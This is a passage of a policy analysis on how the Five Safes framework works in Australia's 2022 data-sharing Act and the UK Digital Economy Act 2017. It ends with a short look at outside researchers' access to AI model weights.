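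Parliament responded by moving much of the protection for personal information into fixed rules. Australian Government (2023), the formal reply to the Senate inquiry, lists the main amendments. The table pairs some of these with the concerns behind them.

| Concern | Rule in the Act | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians need not prefer de-identified data | Policy and research projects may use personal information only with consent, or if they cannot proceed without it and meet further conditions | The custodian decides whether the project could proceed without it |
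| The consent exception is too broad | Having to ask a very large number of people is not enough by itself; the agreement must explain why seeking consent is impracticable | Custodians can use other exceptions that do not depend on this test |
| Recipients could release output containing personal information | The person must consent | The privacy regulator had wanted a complete ban |
| Recipients could re-identify people | Agreements covering de-identified data must forbid it | A dishonest recipient could ignore the ban |
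| Foreign access could threaten security | Foreign entities cannot become accredited, and agreements need registration before data move | A university can give a foreign national access if the agreement names that person |

Parliament also required express consent for sharing biometric data, such as fingerprints, and prohibited recipients from storing or accessing shared personal information outside Australia. Unlike the Five Safes, these rules set requirements that apply regardless of how custodians judge the other controls.

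The first rule in the table is a substantial improvement on the Bill because an agency can no longer give a researcher names merely for convenience. It only partly resolves the AMA's concern about Medicare records, however, because the researcher does not always have to show that consent is impracticable. One alternative to showing this is to access the data through systems controlled by an accredited data service provider. The users must then be named individuals with suitable experience, qualifications or training, and the provider must have controls to prevent or minimise identification.

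The Act allows some trading between dimensions. Strong control over people and settings can justify using personal information without consent, but only if the project cannot proceed without that information and the public interest justifies using it. This is easier to defend than a general licence to balance five ratings, because the Act specifies which controls must be present.

Parliament still did not define "public interest", and the Commissioner set out the weighing test later, in the Code. Where that test applies, custodians must consider harms to individuals and groups, including harms to privacy. A project may proceed even if it harms some groups, provided the overall benefits are greater.

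Culnane and Rubinstein had objected to this reasoning in the draft Bill's consultation paper. They feared that applicants would assess the risks of their own projects and exaggerate the benefits, at the expense of vulnerable groups. The Code makes the weighing more explicit, but does not require an independent person to do it.

### The recipient who breaks the rules

Culnane and Rubinstein based their charge of a "weak threat model" on the example of a recipient who trains an advertising model on shared records and then deletes the records. They wrote that the principles are rules about process and place no technical barrier to this.

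The Act forbids what this recipient does. Its definition of output is broad enough to include a trained model, and the Code's examples include mathematical models. The agreement must prohibit the recipient from using the data for unapproved purposes and from creating any output beyond the agreed final output and what is needed to produce it. Deleting the records would not make the model lawful to use. Culnane and Rubinstein said the difficulty is finding out that the model exists.

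Whether anyone could find out about the training depends on where it takes place. If the records stay on a service provider's system, the provider can log the training and inspect any files the user tries to remove. If a university receives de-identified records on its own computers, the custodian may have to rely on what the university tells it. The Act provides for controlled access but does not require it for every project.

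Their submission described another loophole, this one in the draft Bill's ban on sharing data for enforcement purposes. An agency might use shared records to study which behaviours are associated with breaking the rules, and call this policy research. It could then apply the resulting model to its own records to choose whom to investigate.

The Act is stricter than the draft they quoted. A purpose may relate to enforcement only "in a general way", and nobody may carry out a listed enforcement activity, such as detecting an offence, as part of it. The model would also still count as output, which the recipient cannot use for enforcement. But when someone else receives a copy through an authorised release, that copy leaves the scheme and the Act's limits on use no longer apply to it. For example, an enforcement agency can read a researcher's lawfully published finding that certain regions have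 high rates of non-compliance.

Accreditation should keep some dishonest or careless recipients out, but the 2020 Bill would have accredited many federal bodies automatically when they applied. The privacy regulator objected that every applicant should undergo the same assessment, including departments already subject to government security rules. The medical association was worried about the role of the scheme's regulator, the National Data Commissioner, who would promote data sharing, advise agencies on it and investigate complaints about agreements on which the Commissioner might have advised.

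Research bodies generally saw less danger in the Bill. Research Australia, which represents health and medical researchers, pointed out that agencies already shared data and that breaches were already possible. It thought common rules could reduce the risk. This argument is fair where the Act replaces an informal arrangement with a registered agreement and criminal penalties, but weaker where a secrecy law had previously prevented the sharing.

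*Privacy Act Submission*, a document on Rubinstein's website, recommends that privacy law favour technical measures that protect against an identified threat model, and that de-identified data count as personal information until someone proves the protection adequate. The 2022 Act takes neither step. According to a note to its definition of personal information, de-identified information is no longer personal. A custodian who wrongly believes that a file is de-identified may therefore also wrongly believe that the Act's strictest privacy rules do not apply to it.

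## How the Australian Act has worked since 2022

A custodian that satisfies the 2022 Act's five principles still has a duty under the Privacy Act to protect the personal information it shares. Hildenbrand doubts that applying the principles is enough to meet that duty. She bases her argument on legal documents because agencies have hardly used the 2022 Act. Stephen King, who reviewed the Act for the government in 2025, found only eight registered data sharing agreements.

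### The duty to take reasonable steps

Under Australian Privacy Principle 11, an organisation must take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect the personal information it holds from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. It must usually destroy or de-identify the information once it no longer needs it. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the organisation's size, the sensitivity of the information and the harm a breach could cause. The courts have said little about the duty, so Hildenbrand works out what it requires from the privacy regulator's investigations of past breaches.

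Sharing records does not end a custodian's duty to protect them. An organisation "holds" any information it possesses or controls, which is commonly read to include records that a custodian has shared but still controls through an agreement. In one case, a contractor to the Australian Red Cross Blood Service accidentally published personal information on the internet. The Blood Service had adequate safeguards of its own, but the regulator found that it had not taken reasonable steps because its contract did not set clear security requirements that matched the scale and sensitivity of the records. The Blood Service also had no way to check on the contractor and had kept information for longer than it needed to.

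Other investigations faulted the hotel company Marriott for poor security monitoring and a firm called Australian Recoveries & Collections for inadequate staff training. From these cases Hildenbrand draws up a list of what the regulator expects:

- security and risk policies that the organisation actually carries out
- suitable contracts with third parties
- limits on how long anyone keeps the data
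- staff training in privacy and security
- audits or reports on whether recipients are complying

Following an independent security standard also helps, as it did for Sony and Epsilon, but is not compulsory. The duty is to take proper care, and meeting it does not guarantee that the records are secure.

The duty overlaps with the five principles, but satisfying them does not guarantee that a custodian has met the duty. A custodian that applied the setting principle thoroughly would probably do much of what the regulator expects. Hildenbrand is concerned that the principles do not specify which controls an official should look for or when an arrangement is too dangerous to approve.

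Since a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, reasonable steps expressly include both technical and organisational measures, so a custodian cannot rely entirely on secure computers or entirely on well-run teams. This sharpens the difference from the Five Safes, which does not limit trade-offs between dimensions in this way.

### Four agreement templates

A data sharing agreement could supply the detail that the principles lack. Hildenbrand compared four government templates to find out whether agreements do this. Officials fill in these templates, often with little help from a lawyer.

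| Template | Security | Retention | Staff training | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal (2022) | The parties describe the physical and computer environment | The parties record what will happen to the data at the end | No requirement | No requirement |
| Australian Capital Territory | Much the same, but the parties also state whether the recipient complies with ISO 27001 | As in the federal template | No requirement | No requirement |
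| South Australia | The parties tick "yes" or "no" to whether accidental disclosure or access is unlikely | As in the federal template | No requirement | No requirement |
| Victoria | The parties must comply with the state's security standards and complete a security risk assessment | The recipient must securely destroy the data once it no longer needs them | No requirement | The parties may record audit arrangements but need not have any |

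The first three templates give officials no guidance on what to do with a bad answer. In South Australia, someone who ticks "no" to the question about accidental disclosure can continue to the next page. In the Australian Capital Territory, an official who learns that a recipient does not follow ISO 27001 must decide alone whether that matters.

Victoria's template is the strongest because it holds the parties to a standard they did not write. The security risk assessment also usually brings in technical staff. Most templates call for a privacy impact assessment, but the people who prepare those often lack technical training and may miss a weakness in the recipient's systems.

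The Victorian standard comes from the state's privacy and data security regulator, not from the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie could fairly cite this template as an example of how they want custodians to use the framework, with an outside standard setting the minimum. The other three are closer to what the critics fear.

Even the Victorian template has large gaps. None of the four templates requires the recipient to have security policies, sets duties for subcontractors or gives the custodian a right to inspect the recipient's systems. Victoria's agreement is also not legally binding and covers only sharing between state departments that have signed up to it. Its explanatory notes let the parties replace any part of the form, although Hildenbrand thinks this freedom was not meant to override the security requirements.

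Hildenbrand compared blank templates, not completed agreements or the breaches that followed, so she cannot show that Victoria has fewer breaches. Federal officials could write strict conditions into their form, and Victorian officials could ignore the findings of a security assessment. She also works for the Victorian government, though anyone can check her reasons against the documents. In February 2025 the National Data Commissioner's office replaced the federal template with one that its online platform, Dataplace, generates for each project.

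She recommends that custodians add the missing protections to their agreements immediately, since this requires no change in the law. They would also need staff to run the audits and make sure that recipients fix any problems. King's review, by contrast, concluded that agreements are already too demanding.

### Eight agreements in three years

Not many agencies have used the 2022 Act, according to the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), which King led. Hildenbrand had expected many to use it because it gives them a clear legal basis for sharing data. King is a member of the Productivity Commission, whose 2017 inquiry prompted the legislation. He gave his report to the finance minister in November 2025, and she tabled it in Parliament on 3 March 2026.

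King found that the Act had not achieved its objectives. All eight registered agreements were between federal agencies for one project, the National Disability Data Asset, which brings together de-identified records about people with disability from across the country. Custodians had not agreed to any other request under the Act. The agencies working on the disability project told King they would stop using the Act because it was too difficult.

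In June 2024, by contrast, 19 federal agencies reported more than 11,000 data sharing agreements outside the Act. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an informal, voluntary survey by the Commissioner's office. Some of the agreements may be older than the Act, and others may be for purposes it excludes, such as enforcement. The survey therefore does not show what proportion of eligible sharing took place outside the Act. But if only one in every hundred agreements could have come under the Act, that would be 110 agreements, almost 14 times the number registered.

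Demand from users has also been low. The Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in May 2026, gives figures to the end of March. By then the Commissioner had accredited 41 bodies, which had submitted 39 requests under the Act through Dataplace, up from 37 six months earlier. These and 25 requests made outside the Act had led to 27 instances of data sharing. The Commissioner's office has about 40 permanent staff and had a budget of $16.7 million in 2024–25.

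So little data has been shared under the Act that nobody can tell from experience whether its version of the Five Safes protects people. The Commissioner's office had handled 22 complaints by September 2025, and none was about data shared under the Act. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of protection, because the Act has been the basis for only one project and none of the data has gone to a university.

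### Why custodians avoided the Act

King counted just under 70 requirements for a data sharing agreement, spread across the Act and two legally binding codes. Many apply only in certain cases, such as when a project uses personal information, but officials have to understand all of them to know which apply. Using the Act is voluntary, and most large custodians already had other legal powers to share data. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare told King it saw little need for the Act. The Department of Health said the procedures it had developed over decades were more efficient.

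Agencies also had trouble with the Act's idea of a "project". They thought the Act worked best when one custodian gave specific data to one user for a narrow purpose, and that each transfer needed separate approval. They found it hard to tell whether the Act allowed data to flow in both directions or let them build a permanent collection of linked records. In the original Five Safes, the project was usually one piece of research in a laboratory. A national data collection is harder to assess as a project because many people will use it for purposes not yet known.

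Section 25 also lets custodians refuse any request, and no one can review their decisions. When several custodians control the same data, each has a veto. King found that custodians across government often refused requests, even for de-identified data, without a clear justification or any discussion with the applicant.

Delays were also common. Custodians took an average of 39 days to assess a request under the Act, but two agencies averaged 79 and 111 days. Monash University said that its researchers had waited three months for answers to a few requests, and that the agency then told them to apply again through its own process.

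Accreditation should have spared custodians from assessing each recipient from scratch, but some still asked accredited bodies for further security assessments. Federal agencies also refused to let Monash use its own secure research environment, which the Commissioner's office had accredited, and sent its researchers to a different one. A custodian may have good reasons to check an environment itself, since accreditation is not specific to a dataset. But the Department of Finance review warns that keeping copies of the same data in several environments increases the risk of a breach, so a custodian's caution about one environment can make the data less secure overall.

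King attributes much of the reluctance to share data to incentives. The custodian pays for the work of sharing and takes the blame if something goes wrong, while the benefits go to researchers and the public. He thinks officials have become more cautious since 2017 because of several large data breaches and the royal commission into Robodebt.

Some of the organisations that most wanted data could not apply for it under the Act. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute runs the GenV study, which follows children born in Victoria between 2021 and 2023 and their parents. Nearly 125,000 Victorians have agreed to let it link their records, including Medicare records. But only governments and universities can become accredited users, so the institute has to apply to each custodian separately, and an application often takes about six months.

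### Too loose and too prescriptive

Critics of the Five Safes call it too loose, while King calls the Act built on it too prescriptive. Both can be right, because the critics object to how little protection the rules guarantee and King objects to how much work they create. For example, a clause in the 2022 federal template requires the parties to "describe in detail" the computer systems that will transmit, store and give access to the data. Writing this description takes time, yet the parties could describe a completely unsuitable system and still comply with the clause.

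King's remedy is a principles-based law, which states the result Parliament wants instead of the steps people must take. The 2022 Act contains five principles, but King does not consider it truly principles-based, because custodians can apply the principles only through a very detailed set of rules. In his view, a principles-based approach is "more than simply legislating the 'Five Safes'".

He would keep the five principles and add guidance on how to satisfy them. For example, letting users see the data only through a secure access service might be enough to satisfy the setting principle, although someone would still have to assess the project as a whole. The main condition for sharing would be that the parties document the arrangement appropriately and tell the public enough about it, rather than that they make a detailed agreement. The Commissioner could provide templates for different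 kinds of project.

This is close to the regulation that Green and Ritchie want alongside the framework. King leaves most of the detail to codes and guidance, which he wants to be practical documents with checklists and case studies. The quality of the new templates would therefore matter a great deal. If they resembled the 2022 federal template, they would reduce custodians' paperwork without giving them a firmer standard.

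King reports that those who made submissions generally agreed that the Five Safes is a suitable way to assess and reduce risk. The main exception he names is the Australian Computer Society, which wanted a numerical measure of the risk of disclosure from outputs. He accepts that such a measure may suit some cases, but thinks the Five Safes is more flexible because numbers will not always be appropriate. This agreement is good evidence that agencies and researchers find the framework workable, but they could not say whether decisions made under the Act had been safe, because there had been so few.

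The society also worried that principles without concrete standards would leave custodians unsure how to share data safely. King replies that no law can cover every situation, and that adding rules for particular cases makes the purpose of a principle harder to see. He gives the same answer to a submission that asked for a more precise public interest test, arguing that some worthwhile projects would not fit any list Parliament drew up.

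King expects more requests of this kind if the government takes his advice. The original Bill was also meant to be principles-based, but it gained much of its detail in Parliament. Some additions, such as the limits on using personal information without consent, answered specific privacy objections. A simpler Act would have to meet those objections another way.

King suggests that the Act's privacy protections should match the Privacy Act instead of going beyond it. One option he mentions is to authorise any sharing the Privacy Act would permit. This would need careful drafting, because the Privacy Act permits disclosures that another law authorises, so each Act could end up relying on the other. The change would also give more weight to the duty to take reasonable steps, and so to the contract terms that Hildenbrand wants. King says he is not proposing to remove protection for sensitive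 information, and that people will apply protections more reliably if they can understand them.

### Making agreement the default

According to the Department of Finance review, a simpler Act would not be enough by itself because custodians could still refuse every request. King therefore recommends that custodians agree to share unless they have a reasonable ground for refusal. They would consider the recipient's level of accreditation, the sensitivity of the data, what could be done to reduce the risk and how much work the request would involve. An applicant could appeal to a more senior official in the agency and then to the Commissioner. King also suggests considering whether the minister should be able to order sharing as a last resort.

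He argues that custodians hold data on behalf of the public and should let others use them for the public's benefit. The present right of refusal is unfair to a university that has paid for accreditation and cannot challenge a refusal. But it also protects the people in the records. When the law does not say how much protection is enough, an official who is uneasy about a project can still stop it without proving that the danger is unacceptable. If Parliament limits that right, the official will need a standard to justify a refusal, and the critics' complaint that the Five Safes lacks one will matter more.

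King also proposes reassuring custodians with a "safe harbour", a rule protecting them from liability if they have taken certain steps. He wants it to be clear that a custodian who follows the Act is not responsible for a recipient's misuse of the data. This could conflict with the reasoning in the Blood Service case, where the regulator held an organisation responsible for a weak contract after its contractor made the mistake. The effect on custodians would depend largely on which steps earn the protection. Parliament could make the protection conditional on a contract with security standards, training, audits and a date for destroying the data, which would give custodians a reason to adopt Hildenbrand's proposals. If custodians only had to show that they had considered the five principles, they would have less reason than they do now to check on recipients.

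### Whether the Act will survive

Section 143 ends the Act on 1 April 2027, five years after it began, unless Parliament intervenes. The Commissioner recommended keeping it with amendments, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory Review of the DAT Act*. King agreed, but he considers three of his 15 recommendations essential: keeping the Act in an amended form, making it principles-based and making agreement to share the default. If the government does not accept them, he thinks Parliament should let the Act's system for authorising sharing lapse.

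The government has been slow to respond. The Department of Finance's briefing for a February 2026 hearing, *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act Review* (2026), described a response as "under consideration", and the May briefing described it as "under development". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no response and no Bill to amend or extend the Act. King had warned that Parliament might need to extend the Act while it worked on amendments, and fewer than four months remain before the Act expires.

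The decision is awkward for the Labor government. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* reports that Labor, then in opposition, pushed for changes to the Bill that narrowed the scheme and strengthened its safeguards. King now wants to open the scheme to more organisations, including non-profit research institutes and Aboriginal community-controlled organisations, and to simplify its rules.

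The government is also rewriting the Privacy Act, and King advised it to coordinate the two reforms. Thomson Geer's *A further stage of privacy reform* describes a draft Bill and a consultation paper with about 40 proposals. If the 2022 Act comes to rely more on the Privacy Act, as King suggests, the outcome of that consultation will affect how well the 2022 Act protects shared records.

If the 2022 Act lapses, most federal data sharing will continue under other laws. Australia will lose a national accreditation scheme that many agencies and universities told King they valued, even though accreditation rarely led to data sharing. The Five Safes will no longer be part of a federal statute, but it will remain in South Australian and Western Australian statutes, and the Bureau of Statistics can go on using it as it did before 2022. King cautions that the problems the Act was supposed to solve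 will also remain.

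## How the UK Digital Economy Act uses the framework

UK researchers have used their data-sharing law far more than Australians have used the 2022 Act. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, reports in the consultation document *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026) more than 6,400 accredited researchers and nearly 1,300 accredited projects under the law, in 12 processing environments.

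Part 5, Chapter 5 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities disclose their information for research. Like the Australian Act, it overrides duties of confidence and most other legal restrictions, but not data protection law. Authorities can choose whether to use it. *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, guidance from the UK tax authority, HMRC, calls the power "permissive" and says HMRC must consider the cost of a disclosure. Chapter 5 covers only research, so officials cannot use it to fill in someone's benefit application.

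### The six conditions

Section 64 sets six conditions for disclosing personal information, which here includes information about companies. The table matches each condition to a dimension of the Five Safes. A "processor" is an organisation or person that links and de-identifies records, or stores them and gives researchers access to them.

| Condition | Dimension | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
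| The records name nobody, and nobody is reasonably likely to deduce whom they describe | Data | How much detail may remain |
| Everyone who prepares the records takes reasonable steps against accidental and deliberate disclosure of identities | Settings | Which steps are reasonable, and where researchers work |
| Only the public authority or a processor discloses the records | None directly | Nothing significant |
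| The Authority has accredited the research | Projects | Most of the criteria |
| The Authority has accredited everyone who prepares, receives or uses the records | People, and partly settings | Most of the criteria |
| Everyone who prepares or discloses the records has regard to a code of practice | Potentially all five | How closely they must follow the code |

To satisfy the de-identification condition, officials must not only remove names but also consider whether someone could deduce an identity by combining the records with other information. The framework's usual question about risk "in the data itself" can lead them to overlook this. The Act does not specify whether they may also take the setting into account, which would let them leave more detail in a file that stays on an isolated system.

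The duty to take reasonable steps applies to the people who prepare the records, not to the researchers who analyse them. No condition requires researchers to work in a secure environment; that requirement comes from how the UK Statistics Authority runs the scheme. The Authority's online guide, *Digital Economy Act*, explains that researchers get access in a secure environment and that the processor controls the disclosure risk in anything they keep or publish.

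Section 66 lets researchers show unpublished results to an accredited reviewer but does not require anyone to review them. The Act therefore leaves almost all control of outputs, and much of the control of settings, to the code of practice and the accreditation rules.

### What accreditation requires

For accreditation, the Act itself requires only that processors be "fit and proper" and that research be in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority decides the other criteria. The current ones are more than five years old, and the Authority published a revised draft for consultation in July 2026.

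Under the draft, a project must mainly serve the public interest in at least one of six ways, such as informing policy or checking existing research. The application must address ethical issues, name every researcher and show that the project needs the data it requests. The researchers must make their results openly available.

Researchers need either a degree that included training in research methods or two years' experience of applied research. They must also take a course on handling data safely and sign a declaration. These requirements exclude careless people better than dishonest ones, because they test competence but otherwise rely mainly on the declaration, with no criminal record check.

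Processors must accept audits, report security breaches and meet cross-government security standards in proportion to the sensitivity of the data. These requirements provide the kind of outside standard that Hildenbrand found missing from the Five Safes, although "in proportion" is open to interpretation. Processors must also block access from outside the UK, including by users who hide their location with a virtual private network. That rule addresses one specific way of evading the controls, but the draft contains no general threat model.

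Accreditation of researchers, processors and projects normally lasts up to five years. The Authority may also suspend and reassess processors when new threats emerge. Both rules partly answer the objection that the Five Safes treats risk as fixed.

### Criminal penalties

Under section 66, a person who receives records for research commits an offence by passing on information from which someone's identity can be deduced, if they know that this breaks the rules or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For HMRC's records, prosecutors need not prove knowledge or recklessness, and the accused must prove that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful or the information was already lawfully public.

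These offences cover disclosure, so a researcher who looks up a neighbour in the data and tells nobody does not commit one. But Green and Ritchie point out that the Data Protection Act 2018 makes most attempts at re-identification a crime.

Another gap arises because the offences cover only other *published* information, while the de-identification condition covers any other information that might reveal an identity. If an insurer could identify people in a file only by matching it with its own private records, a researcher who gave the insurer that file might not commit an offence under section 66, but could lose accreditation.

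Section 66 also has exceptions, including for disclosures to prevent or detect crime and for journalism in the public interest. These exceptions do not apply to HMRC's records, which researchers may pass on outside the research only with HMRC's consent.

### How far the conditions limit trading

A proposal must meet all six conditions before the authority can use the Act to disclose personal information. An unaccredited researcher cannot get access by agreeing to work in an exceptionally secure room, and a project's value cannot justify leaving names in the file. The Australian Act also requires custodians to apply every principle, but its test is whether they have appropriately mitigated the risks "when viewed as a whole".

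Under the UK conditions, therefore, strong controls elsewhere cannot make up for a failure to vet the user, which was the trade-off that most worried Culnane and colleagues. Custodians can still balance one dimension against another once a proposal has met every minimum. For example, a processor with a very secure system might accept more sensitive records than one with a basic system.

Several controls can also fail together, even though the Act requires every condition to be met. An applicant who lies convincingly might get both themselves and their project accredited, because the Authority relies partly on what applicants tell it.

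Each condition in section 64 of the Act is a separate minimum, and on this point the Act is easily confused with the framework. Ed Humpherson, who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, reports that the leaders of the Integrated Data Service, a government platform for data analysis, told him the Five Safes should not be seen as separate minimum standards, because the controls work in combination. This describes the framework fairly, but an official who applied it to section 64 would get the law wrong.

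### Criticism in the UK

Like the Australian critics, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS, 2017) complained about missing standards. It objected that the draft accreditation criteria did not specify what processors' data policies had to achieve: "Processors could have policies that say nothing." The 2026 draft lists five topics that the policies must cover, including breaches, disclosure control and the destruction of data. The Authority would assess whether policies covered these topics adequately, so an empty policy should fail, but the draft does not define "adequate".

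The Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, has been more concerned about useful research that never happens. In *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good* (2023), it recommended that the Authority review the Five Safes because new technologies for sharing data had appeared since the framework was developed, researchers were linking data in more complex ways, and a great many data services relied on the framework. The regulator asked whether any part of the framework or its supporting material needed updating, but did not find the framework unsafe.

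Humpherson later suggested replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". He gives the example of a researcher looking for links between wealth and health who does not yet know which variables matter. Under project approval, the researcher may have to name the variables in advance, then apply again if they turn out to be the wrong ones. Approval for a programme would cover a broad area of research, so the researcher could try other variables in the same datasets without a new application.

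Ritchie supported moving away from tightly prescribed projects. He told Humpherson that researchers ask for as much data as possible at the start because changing an approved project takes so long. If he is right, strict control over projects can weaken control over data, since researchers obtain variables they may never use.

Other experts thought the choice of word mattered less, because what one organisation calls a programme another calls a project. They noted that some broadly defined projects had gone ahead during the pandemic. They also suggested helping researchers choose variables before applying, by giving them better descriptions of the data or synthetic versions of it. This would deal with Humpherson's example without weakening project review.

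Parliament would probably not need to amend the Act to allow safe programmes, because section 64 requires the Authority to accredit "research", and the narrower word "project" comes from the accreditation criteria. Under safe programmes, however, reviewers would know less about what they were approving, and researchers would see more variables about each person, which would make people easier to identify. The requirements for de-identification and accredited researchers would limit the added risk.

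The Office for Statistics Regulation's 2024 follow-up report, *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good*, said the Authority and its accreditation panel had agreed to engage with the recommended review and had discussed safe programmes. The Authority's 2025 review covered the accreditation criteria, and the resulting draft still requires approval for every project.

The follow-up report also found "a failure to deliver" data sharing across government. Researchers complained of delays in getting access to data and approval for outputs, and of having to publish every analysis done under the Act. Longer waits at one secure environment had discouraged an organisation from applying there again.

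The 2026 draft addresses both complaints. Processors would have to set reasonable timescales for preparing data and checking outputs, and in exceptional cases the Authority could let researchers delay publication or leave out some details.

### The pupil database

The Department for Education's disclosures to companies show how much depends on which law an agency uses. In *Who controls children's education data?* (2022), Emma Day and colleagues counted 467 shares with outside organisations in the department's records of data sharing from May 2018 to June 2021. Of these, 117 were with companies, and 84 of those involved the National Pupil Database, which holds details such as pupils' names, addresses, ethnicity and special educational needs.

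Day and colleagues report that 18 of the 84 included direct identifiers such as names or pupil numbers, and that the department sent the data straight to the recipient in 16 of those 18 cases. They give these proportions as 23% and 84%. Both percentages fit a total of 19 rather than 18, since 19 is 23% of 84 and 16 is 84% of 19, so the figure of 18 is probably a mistake. They later refer to 14 high-risk shares with companies without explaining the difference. The exact number is uncertain, but there was more than one such case.

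None of these shares of identifiable records could have met the conditions in section 64, which require the records to be de-identified. The Department for Education's *How DfE shares personal data* cites regulations from 2009 as the department's power to share pupils' personal data with researchers and certain other bodies. According to Day and colleagues, a 2013 amendment widened access beyond academic researchers. The department uses the 2017 Act only for records that the Office for National Statistics has already de-identified. Its public register, *DfE external data shares* (2017), refers readers to a separate list for disclosures under section 64.

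Day and colleagues treat the pupil database as subject to the 2017 Act, and say the Act restricts research sharing to de-identified data. This restriction applies only to sharing under the Act's own power. Section 65 leaves other legal powers to share data intact.

The department says all its data are subject to the Five Safes, whichever law it uses. But the controls are very different when it sends data directly to an organisation.

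| Dimension | Access under the 2017 Act | Direct supply by the department |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The Authority accredits the research | The department's own panel, which includes some outside experts, approves the request |
| People | The Authority accredits each researcher | Users provide a basic criminal record certificate, complete training and sign a declaration |
| Settings | A secure environment run by an accredited processor | The recipient's own systems, after checks on computer and building security |
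| Data | De-identified | The department avoids direct identifiers "where possible" |
| Outputs | The processor checks them | The recipient agrees to follow the terms of the agreement |

Some recipients needed to know who the pupils were. King's College London, for example, hired the consultancy Kantar to recruit people for a survey about education and training after age 16, which would have been very difficult without contact details. Ten of the direct transfers were for projects commissioned by the department, other government agencies or universities. Four contained highly sensitive data about children's contact with social services. Day and colleagues could not tell whether anyone checked that recipients deleted the data on time.

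They consider these transfers inconsistent with the Five Safes, but call the framework "robust when used as originally intended". Green and Ritchie would presumably also blame the implementation. But they accept that a dimension may have no controls if the overall combination is appropriate. The framework therefore does not prohibit sending named records to a company under contract, although section 64 prohibits this for research under the 2017 Act.

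The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, reprimanded the department in November 2022 after betting companies used its Learning Records Service database to check people's ages. The 84 shares came from the separate pupil database, so the reprimand does not show that they were unlawful.

The Information Commissioner's 2020 audit of the Department for Education found that some sharing decisions bypassed the department's approval panel, and that the panel did not consistently assess whether applications complied with data protection law. The department now shares data through the Office for National Statistics' secure service by default, but it still allows some organisations to receive data directly.

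### Principles and accreditation together

Green and Ritchie see the 2017 Act as a good example of principles and accreditation working together. In 2002, a 1947 law governed access to business records at the Office for National Statistics. It was written on the assumption that the records would be used only to produce tables, so giving researchers access took extensive legal negotiation. A 2007 Act created a simpler route for "approved researchers". In Green and Ritchie's account, the 2017 Act then set out principles for access and a system for accrediting projects, people, settings and outputs.

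They describe data as "effectively the residual" in this system, meaning that custodians adjust the detail in a file after settling the other controls. That may be how custodians work in practice, but it understates what the Act requires. The Act makes de-identification a separate condition, so custodians can adjust the detail only if the data remain de-identified.

The 2026 consultation supports the argument that this kind of law adapts easily. The Authority can introduce rules on cloud computing, AI tools and disguised locations without new legislation. It must consult on changes to the accreditation criteria, but only changes to the code have to go before Parliament. This flexibility also means the Authority could weaken many of the rules on settings and outputs without a parliamentary vote.

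The number of projects shows that fixed conditions do not necessarily stop researchers from using a data-sharing law. But the UK had an advantage because it already had a working research laboratory and a scheme for approving researchers. The number of projects also does not show much about how safe they were. Assessing that would require figures on breaches and attempted misuse.

### Health data and reform

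The Act largely excludes health and adult social care. A public authority cannot use section 64 to disclose information it holds for its work in either field, and a body that works only in those fields cannot use the power at all. A university studying whether housing benefit keeps people out of hospital could seek the benefit records under the 2017 Act but would need another legal route to the hospital records. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Processes* found that researchers still lacked guidance on the laws governing access to health data.

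The exclusion depends on why an organisation holds the information, not on whether the information concerns health. If a body with no health or care functions surveyed people about their illnesses, the exclusion would not apply to their answers.

Parliament has barely changed the research power since 2017. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 altered only a cross-reference in Chapter 5. The Office for Statistics Regulation said in *Innovation and regulatory evolution* (2026) that its 2024 recommendations on data sharing remained relevant. The consultation on the accreditation criteria was due to close on 23 October 2026. The Authority cannot use the new criteria to bring in health records, because the 2017 Act itself excludes them.

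## Whether the same flaws would appear in outside access to AI model weights

The UK and Australian Acts both concern a public body that holds records and needs a legal power to share them. The weights of a leading AI model usually belong to a private company, which can choose whether to show them to outsiders. No statute appears to apply the Five Safes to weight access, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for doing so. The closest is one sentence in *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers make AI systems available. In a passage about outside researchers and closed models, the paper mentions the Five Safes as an existing way to manage research access to data.

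Green and Ritchie limited their 2023 article to research uses of public-sector data. They excluded operational uses such as AI modelling because these present different challenges, and they do not claim that the framework suits model weights. Any judgement about whether the critics' objections apply to weights therefore rests on reasoning and some evidence from AI evaluation and from secure research environments that already handle trained models.

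### What outsiders can see now

Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it. Developers of closed models usually let outside evaluators send prompts and read the answers, but not examine the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels for describing evaluators' access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

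| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal details, such as the probability of each possible next word, and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
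| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, often requires access to the weights, according to *Beyond Release*. Evaluators rarely get this access. They are also short of time. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

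Developers limit outside access partly because they fear leaks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found that companies make access decisions ad hoc and that no shared international standard exists. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google, and drew mainly on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

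OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already resembles trading one dimension off against another. OpenAI vets security researchers and then lets them use more permissive versions of its models, so stronger control over people makes up for weaker restrictions on what the model will do. However, OpenAI keeps the weights, so it can cut off anyone who abuses the arrangement.

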